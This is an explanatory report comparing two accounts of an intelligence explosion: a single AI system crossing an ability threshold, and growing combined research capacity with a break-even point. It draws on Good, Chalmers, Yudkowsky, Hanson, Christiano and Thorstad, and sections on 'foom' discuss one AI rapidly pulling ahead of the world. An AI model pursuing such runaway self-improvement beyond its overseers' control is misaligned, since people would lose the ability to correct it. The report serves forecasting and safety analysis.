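# Does an intelligence explosion need one system to cross a threshold, or only rising research capacity?

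## What are the two accounts of an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, driven by AI systems that do AI research. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes explicit Good's implied step, that the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI systems.

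For decades people did nearly all of that work. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's Claude models now write more than 80% of the code that goes into its codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. There are two competing accounts of what would turn this kind of help into an intelligence explosion. In the single-system threshold model, the explosion starts when one AI system reaches a critical level of ability. In the research-capacity model, it depends on the total research that all AI systems and people do together, which also grows when there are more systems or they work faster.

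### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as able as a person across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the median human as the standard. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only breadth.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than people at almost every task. Some definitions also require it to outperform large organisations of experts. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not ASI because Go is the only task at which it surpasses people.

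Takeoff is the passage from AGI to ASI, and its speed is how quickly this happens. Takeoff and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. AI that improves AI is only one of the four routes from AGI to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe. The others are more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, and large collectives of AGI systems working together. An explosion could also begin before AGI exists. AI research is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success, so AI may master it while remaining worse than people at much else.

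"Recursive self-improvement" is the most confusing of these terms because writers use it in different senses. They all mean some feedback in which more capable AI models help make better ones. Researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers apply the term to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make the growth rate itself rise, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Favaro and Clark use the last sense and conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Ord uses the broadest sense, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is well under way. The discussion below uses the broad sense because it leaves open how far the process goes.

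"Intelligence explosion" has a loose and a strict meaning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a mathematical extreme in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the equations would stop matching reality some time before that. Cunningham and colleagues call the condition that matters in practice "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster although nobody adds researchers or computer chips.

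Most recent work deals with a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive the process and the stock of chips stays fixed, because software can improve faster than hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI could also improve chip designs or run the factories that make chips, but a new factory takes years to build. Training a new leading model takes about three months.

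### One machine, or a growing workforce

Good had already drawn the single-system picture three years before the famous paper. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was itself constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point Good expected science to advance far faster than any science ever had. (The guess for the date was 1978.)

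In a present-day version of this account, a company trains the first model that can plan and carry out the whole design of its successor. The successor is better at the same job and designs the next model. Before this, people designed the models and progress went at their pace, so the change comes from one system's new ability.

In the research-capacity account, an intelligence explosion needs only a research workforce that keeps growing. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nearly all the new staff would be AI systems, which run around the clock and become more capable every month.

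Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could get. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one human researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction. They assume AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

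Suppose this workforce finds a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. Or suppose the workforce trains a model that can take over a task people had kept for themselves, such as debugging failed training runs. In both cases the company does more research next month than this month, and some of that research enlarges the workforce again. None of the AI researchers needs to be able to build a successor alone.

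Research capacity is the amount of useful research that all researchers, human and artificial, can do in a given time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines it more precisely as the most research output a developer can get by dividing its people and computing power among the tasks that research requires. AI progress raises research capacity by increasing the automated share, which is the fraction of AI research work that AI can do without people, and by increasing efficiency, which is the research output AI produces per unit of computing power on work it can already do.

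The two models disagree about whether acceleration has to wait for one system to become good enough or starts when the combined effort of many systems and people grows fast enough. The number of machines doesn't separate them. Good expected future machines to exchange information so quickly that "one machine or several" would become a matter of definition, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. A brilliant system would also matter in the research-capacity model, since it would add to research capacity as any other researcher does, and perhaps add a great deal more.

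### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on intelligence explosions use "threshold" for three different points, and much confusion comes from switching between them. This report's question can therefore mislead, because it suggests that only one of the two accounts contains a threshold.

The *ability threshold* is a level of ability in one system. Good's machine crosses it when it can design a better machine than its human designers can.

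The *automation threshold* is the point at which AI can do all of the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues require that AI be able to make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company could pass this point and still employ people, because of regulation or because new practices spread slowly. A collection of specialised systems might also pass it even if none of them could do the whole job alone, so no single system needs to have crossed the ability threshold.

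The *break-even threshold* is the point beyond which AI improvements raise research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to find. Research gets harder because people find the easy improvements first. Suppose that one round of improvements raises research capacity by 10%, but the next round needs 15% more research for the same proportional gain. Each round then takes about 4.5% longer than the one before, and progress slows even though AI is improving AI the whole time. If the next round needs only 5% more research, each round takes about 4.5% less time, and progress speeds up. Economists express this balance as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With research fully automated, progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below.

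This third threshold belongs to the AI research process rather than to any AI system. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research. The number is the gain in research productivity that an improvement in AI feeds back, after losses, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and die away if it is below one.

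The name recalls epidemiology, where the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. It depends on how people live and mix as well as on the germ. Burtsev's number similarly depends on the researchers, the chips, the testing procedures and the organisation that turns a good idea into a working model. If a company's AI writes excellent code but nobody has time to check it, the company loses much of the gain. Two companies using the same model could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold.

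A field of companies can cross the threshold even if no single company has. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers or shared tools, the pair's reproduction number in Burtsev's model is 1.1.

So the research-capacity model also has a threshold, at break-even. The three points may fall close together in time, but they need not. A machine that can design better machines will not set off an explosion if the difficulty of finding further improvements rises quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues observe that people often treat full automation as if it guaranteed acceleration, and they give Good's argument as an example. In Forethought's description of automation without an explosion, progress jumps when AI takes over the research, then slows again because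 the loop is too weak. Forethought's rough estimate in 2025 was a 50% chance that the software loop would keep accelerating by itself.

The feedback loop can also sustain itself before research is fully automated. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, though that share shrinks towards zero. The loop can sustain itself if the automated share and the efficiency of AI both rise fast enough.

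### What depends on the answer

The two accounts call for different evidence. If an intelligence explosion depends on one system's ability, the relevant test is how well each new model can design its successor. Companies watching for the automation threshold instead measure how much research AI does without people. Anthropic tracks this. According to Chan and colleagues, in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August the figure was 26%.

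A count like that still cannot locate break-even, which depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate, measuring capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of AI agents that write code, the gain per point has been around 9%, and it has been rising. They consider the calibration tentative. AI companies hold most of the data that would make it more reliable, such as how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

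The two accounts differ in how much warning there would be. If the explosion starts only when one system crosses a threshold, research may proceed at a normal pace beforehand, and any warning would have to come from tests of the system itself. Under the research-capacity model, there would probably be a longer run-up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such a run-up, in which AI speeds up AI development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically.

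Even after a long run-up, it may be hard to tell when the process passes break-even. In Burtsev's model, the amplification starts from almost nothing at break-even, so a process that has just passed it can look like ordinary progress. More chips and staff may also produce rapid progress while the loop is still below break-even. And much of the early acceleration could happen inside AI companies, before outsiders see its products.

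The speed of takeoff also depends on different quantities in the two models. In the single-system model, the main ones are how much the first system to cross the threshold can improve its own design and how soon the improved version is running. In the research-capacity model, they are how far r exceeds one and the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes. Chan and colleagues, who describe the mechanism entirely in terms of an expanding workforce, think this second kind of explosion could still compress years of progress into months.

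## Why would one system crossing a line set it off?

The first version of the argument for a single trigger was very short, and most later versions add steps it left out. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) argues that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The argument then depends on what counts as good enough. Six years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* set the threshold at a machine that far surpasses "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work.

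Designing machines is part of that work, so Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He did not estimate how large each improvement would be compared with the next.

Good explained why machines would not stay at the human level for long. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. On that estimate, doubling the spending would be enough to go from a human-level machine to one that surpasses everyone. Until an ultraintelligent machine was built, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working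 closely together.

### A better designer than whom?

The weak point is the phrase "any man" in Good's definition, which compares the machine with one person at a time. No one person could have built the machine, and a machine can be better than each member of a laboratory but worse than all of them working together.

Suppose a company employs 2,000 researchers, and the best of them does as much work as five average ones. The company then builds a model that is three times as productive as its best researcher. A single copy adds the equivalent of 15 average researchers to a staff of 2,000, an increase of less than 1%. The model meets Good's definition on a reasonable reading, at least for research, but that one copy will hardly change when its successor arrives.

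Good's premises don't require the designer to be a single machine. His argument still holds if "machine" means all the AI systems that a laboratory runs, provided that together they are better designers than the people and machines that came before them. That condition is harder to meet than beating the cleverest person.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades of that. Each step assumes the absence of "defeaters", which are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

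Getting from AI to AI+ takes only what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Computer programs and learning algorithms normally qualify. He notes that biological reproduction does not, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain on a computer also fails to qualify beyond a certain point, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Human engineers could do all of the work at this stage, and no intelligence explosion has begun.

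The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it should be able to create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AI₀ could create. That system, AI₂, can then create AI₃, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

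The argument depends heavily on the word "proportionate". If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations there are. On Chalmers's account, the thesis only needs to hold within some class of systems, for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

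Chalmers's argument has the same gap as Good's. AI+ means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, but a research community will create the first AI+. Chalmers can avoid the problem because he lets AI₁ be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. The chain then starts when AI outperforms the community, and the system that first beats the cleverest individual has no special role. He also allows the chain to start below human level, if some otherwise limited system could improve itself. Nor does the chain require general intelligence. Programming ability could drive it, provided that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers.

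### How a machine could outdo a laboratory

The objection that a laboratory is more than its best member has three common replies, which appeal to copying, speed and a difference in kind. These correspond roughly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's collective, speed and quality forms of superintelligence.

Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel state the reply from copying clearly in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They argue that an explosion has one absolute prerequisite, an AGI smart enough to understand its own design, which some call a "seed AGI". A machine that could only run a household would not be enough, because human thinking would still set the pace of AI research. In their account, the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

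So far this is purely a single-system threshold model, but the explosion that follows depends on many copies of that system. Unlike an experienced human scientist, a trained AGI could be duplicated as often as a laboratory's hardware allowed, creating an "instant community" of experts. Loosemore and Goertzel put this copying at the core of the explosion. They expected a slower start if the first AGI needed a supercomputer, since the world could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers suggests that hardware would now limit copying much less.

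Copying does close the gap. In the example of the 2,000 researchers, about 130 copies of the new model would match the whole staff, if their work simply added up. But a model only two-thirds as good would match the staff with 200 copies. When more copies can make up for lower ability, the ability threshold matters only if systems just below it cannot do the job in any quantity. Loosemore and Goertzel assume something close to this when they describe the period before the first qualified AGI as "growth as usual".

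A machine could also have an advantage in speed without being any wiser. Loosemore and Goertzel think speed is the surer route, because depth of thought may have limits that nobody understands, while engineers have been speeding up hardware for decades. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and they consider a thousandfold speed-up from electronics a conservative guess. At that rate, an AGI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

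In a second paper titled *The Singularity*, which answered 26 commentaries on the first, Chalmers went much further and imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so such a being would have to work about 158 million times faster than the entire project. He argued that greater speed and a larger population could together produce something very close to AI++, even if algorithms never got better than the human kind. The example shows where a growing supply of fast thinkers might end up, but it is no guide to the first system to cross the line, which may be only slightly faster than a person. Speed also comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which it starts to matter.

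The remaining possibility is the difference in kind, which is usually illustrated with chimpanzees. They are close relatives of humans, yet no number of them would ever design a computer, however quickly they thought. If AI surpassed people by a similar gap, the number of human researchers would hardly matter.

Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes human evolution as evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that such gaps can open with little extra effort. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version of the point incredibly oversimplified. The species' abilities grew enormously without a matching growth in evolutionary effort. Human ancestors also kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic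 improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

Yudkowsky argues that the evolutionary path from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was probably about as easy as it looks. One objection is that we would look back on a successful path to intelligence however unlikely it had been, since planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody to look back. In reply, he imagines many lockpickers who each try to open five locks in five hours, when each lock takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one was ten times harder than another. Steps in evolution that needed extraordinary luck should likewise be spread about evenly over the history of life, and the stretch from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to be a plausible candidate for such a step.

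The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is decent evidence that modest changes to a mind can have very large effects, and it is the best of the three replies to the objection about laboratories. It is much weaker evidence for a single trigger, because no individual ancestor crossed a line and left the rest behind. A breeding population pulled ahead of the chimpanzees by sharing its improvements, and it later pooled its knowledge through language. The comparison also assumes a gap as large as the one between people and chimpanzees. A system that had just overtaken the cleverest person would not yet be that far ahead, and something would still have to widen its lead.

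### Reinvestment and the crossover point

When an AI uses its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms, it gains more and better thinking, which it can use to make further improvements. Yudkowsky calls these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and the question is how large they are each time.

He introduces the idea with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to is called k. Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and the team held the reaction down with rods that absorb neutrons. They pulled one rod out a few inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then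 settled. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent and a pile does not try to get round its control rods. But the case shows how a small, smooth change in conditions can turn a process that levels off into one that keeps growing. The threshold was a property of the whole pile rather than of any one brick.

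For AI, Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- With k below one, the process fizzles. If improvement grew only with the logarithm of the work put in, for instance, 1,000 units of work would yield about 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting them would raise the yield only to about 6.915.
- With k slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. Any single AI is a tiny part of a world of more than seven billion people, so most improvements to it come from outside. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, whom he had debated in 2008.
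- With k well above one on short timescales, an AI that rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware can improve very quickly, with no need to wait for new chip factories.

None of this requires a single system. Yudkowsky uses "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and he asks whether k could exceed one for a lone AI or for a global population of AIs. He has to add conditions to get a lone winner. In his extreme local case, there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their systems differ too much to share improvements. One project finds a basic algorithm that no other has, and its seven-day lead grows into a large technological gap. In the opposite extreme, many projects trade improvements and the whole population takes off, though no part of it could do so alone.

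Yudkowsky leans towards the local case, in which one system pulls ahead of all others, mainly because he expects very large returns. In an extreme example that even he finds implausible, a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and no rival would find the trick in that time. Since his single-system explosion depends on very high returns, someone who expects moderate returns can accept his account of reinvestment but reject the idea that one system would pull ahead.

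Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses a similar balance as a fraction. In Thorstad's summary (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024), the rate at which intelligence changes equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's does.

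Very little need happen at crossover. Suppose people supply 100 units of design effort a month and AI supplies 90. A few months later, people still supply 100 and AI supplies 110, so the process has passed crossover. Total effort has risen about 11%, from 190 to 210. If recalcitrance has risen by 20% in the meantime, progress is about 8% slower than before. The source of further growth does change around crossover, because from then on a given percentage rise in AI's ability adds more to total effort than the same percentage rise in human effort. This is true whether the AI effort comes from one machine or a million copies, since crossover depends on AI's combined share of total effort.

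### Would the growth last?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he finds the main arguments for the singularity hypothesis too weak. He takes the hypothesis to say that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design capacity led to a large difference in the result, since Turing designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been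 more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers can answer the objection about intelligence by making design ability itself the capacity that grows, but he has no comparable answer to the objection that one early example cannot support a claim about dozens of later generations. In his reply to commentators, he wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on it.

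The most basic of Thorstad's five general reasons for doubt is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and fast growth today is poor evidence of fast growth over many orders of magnitude. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The best answer is to make a weaker claim. Loosemore and Goertzel argue only for a rise of two or three orders of magnitude, and Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months. Ord adds that even if explosive growth fits the facts for only a short time, it could still cover a very large range of capabilities. These weaker claims also need evidence, but the example of population levelling off does not count against them.

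He also cites physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. Such limits must stop growth at some point, but that point could be far away. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to halt near the highest possible intelligence. Better algorithms also don't need smaller transistors, so physical limits are a weaker objection to an explosion driven by software alone.

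Thorstad also argues from measurement, citing work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a strong objection to inferring an intelligence explosion from hardware trends. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, and every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had conceded that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one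 on which it fails. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done, which game ratings don't measure.

Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process and the remaining tenth takes as long as ever, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That would still turn a decade of progress into a year, but it would not produce the unending acceleration in the boldest forecasts. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that better researchers also find quicker ways to run experiments. They argue that it would be an odd coincidence if laboratories had run out of scientists they could afford just as experiments reached their maximum speed. Their evidence is weak, consisting of anecdotes about companies that complain about staff shortages but never about how long natural processes take.

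Thorstad's remaining objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending; in the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, not the researcher. A single brilliant system would therefore face the same problem as a large population.

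The best answer is that chips kept improving through that eighteenfold fall because companies put vastly more people and money into research. Ord finds the same effect in a standard economic growth model in which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in that model cannot even stay exponential. But if better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, progress can accelerate despite the rising difficulty, provided the loop is past break-even. Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips cannot show whether it is, because the products of those industries did not do the research.

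## Would weaker systems have sped things up already?

Loosemore and Goertzel expected "growth as usual" until the first qualified AGI started work. The main objection is that before a laboratory can build an AI that does all of AI research, it can probably build one that does most of it, and that weaker system will already have made research faster. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, describes the expected order: early coding tools speed up progress a little, systems that help find good settings for a model speed it up more, and nearly human-level systems working on their own could do the vast majority of the research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson asks whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or whether AI nearly as capable will exist many years earlier.

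### Hanson and the company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast, local rise in one AI's ability.) Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The firm keeps its main improvements private and plans to continue this way until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

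The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, and also showed hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had both the feedback loop and a long head start, but the tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

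Hanson expected AI to be similar. If systems improve mainly by gaining more and better content, and developers share standards and copy one another, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly while no single project gets far ahead. A lone system could get far ahead only through a dense series of deep insights into how to design AI. Hanson pointed out that twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even this "nowhere near enough".

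Based on past transitions, Hanson thought the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster at some point in the next century, after a changeover lasting several years. But he read Yudkowsky as expecting one AI to go from weak and unnoticed to dominating the world within a few weeks.

Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue, as Hanson had, that AI systems won't race ahead of each other than to argue that AI systems as a group won't race ahead of people. The reply is fair, and it shows that little of Hanson's case counts against an intelligence explosion as such. A whole sector that improves very quickly, with many contributors and no clear leader, fits the research-capacity model well.

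His other answer was that a self-improving AI's growth curve should be flat below some threshold and explosive above it. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) supports this with the example of Fermi's nuclear pile, which passed its critical point although its builders changed it only in small steps. Yudkowsky added that an AI would grow less smoothly than a pile, because nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

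However, the pile is a poor model for a world in which little happens before the threshold. Below the critical point, each added neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out but contains 1/(1−k) neutrons on average, where k is the pile's multiplication factor. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and nearly 1,700 when k is 0.9994. Fermi's instruments detected this strong multiplication well before his pile became self-sustaining.

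*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate, concluded that Hanson's predictions had done "a little better", though its readers disagreed about much of the scoring. The reviewer attributed the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred small changes, as Hanson would have expected, while a commenter attributed most of it to much greater computing power. Hanson also made a large mistake in admiring Cyc, a project in which people entered knowledge by hand, and Yudkowsky made one in underestimating how much computing power would matter. The record doesn't settle much about takeoff, because the scoring is disputed and both men were wrong about important things.

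### Christiano and the slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revived the objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is misleading, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

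Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay online. Yudkowsky's most general objection was that a predecessor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, he said, nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also cited chimpanzees and humans.

In response to the chimpanzee example, Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, while engineers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. He therefore expected the AI that corresponds to a chimpanzee to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the leap from apes to humans happened whatever evolution was selecting for. That leap shows that a jump is possible, but not that AI developers will come across one before their weaker systems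 have become useful for research.

They disagreed similarly about AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky saw as a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought jumps like this happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led. He expected such jumps to become rare as spending grew, because well-funded projects soon make the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky also rejected economic output as a gauge. He expected ordinary growth of about 5% a year to continue until the world suddenly ended, because regulation and bureaucracy hold the economy back more than a shortage of clever designs does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes years. This objection is much stronger against Christiano's four-year test than against the idea behind it, because an AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a model write its training code. Research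 inside such companies could accelerate for some time while the economy hardly changes.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about feedback. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that way, and that there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. A gap that large does appear, but only after many rounds. After 100 rounds, the first process has shrunk by about 10% and the second has grown by about 11%. After 10,000 rounds, the first has almost vanished and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. If each round takes months, crossing a factor of one doesn't by itself cause a sudden change. That would also require very short rounds or a factor that keeps rising well above one.

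Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, so he saw no reason for this to wait until a system could double its ability in ten seconds. If some system could explode in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first. In his own scenario, AI first makes the whole field twice as fast. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three months.

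Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed largely over how long AI would stay mediocre. Christiano thought AI's impact would take about a year to double around the time it matched human output. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant by evolution's standards. He guessed that the equivalent period for AI might be a month, or even an hour. That scaling is the weakest part of his case, because it applies a ratio from one case to a process whose speed depends on training runs and experiments.

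Coding tools have since provided some evidence. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and that programming would speed up significantly well before any intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should greatly surprise him. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code while people were still directing the research. That fits Christiano's prediction, although the change took less than a year and a half.

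### How often does technology jump?

Christiano's argument relies partly on the belief that a worse version of a technology usually comes first and has much of the same effect. The research group AI Impacts tested something close to this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measures each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 has delivered 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

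The group examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. It found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of the trends, and jumps of more than a century in 15. In total, 63 events produced 88 jumps of more than ten years. Many of these jumps came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the past, and these events affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

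Even that figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rougher count of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a "big" discontinuity. The paper supposes that perhaps a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the sample and would make large jumps uncommon but not extremely rare.

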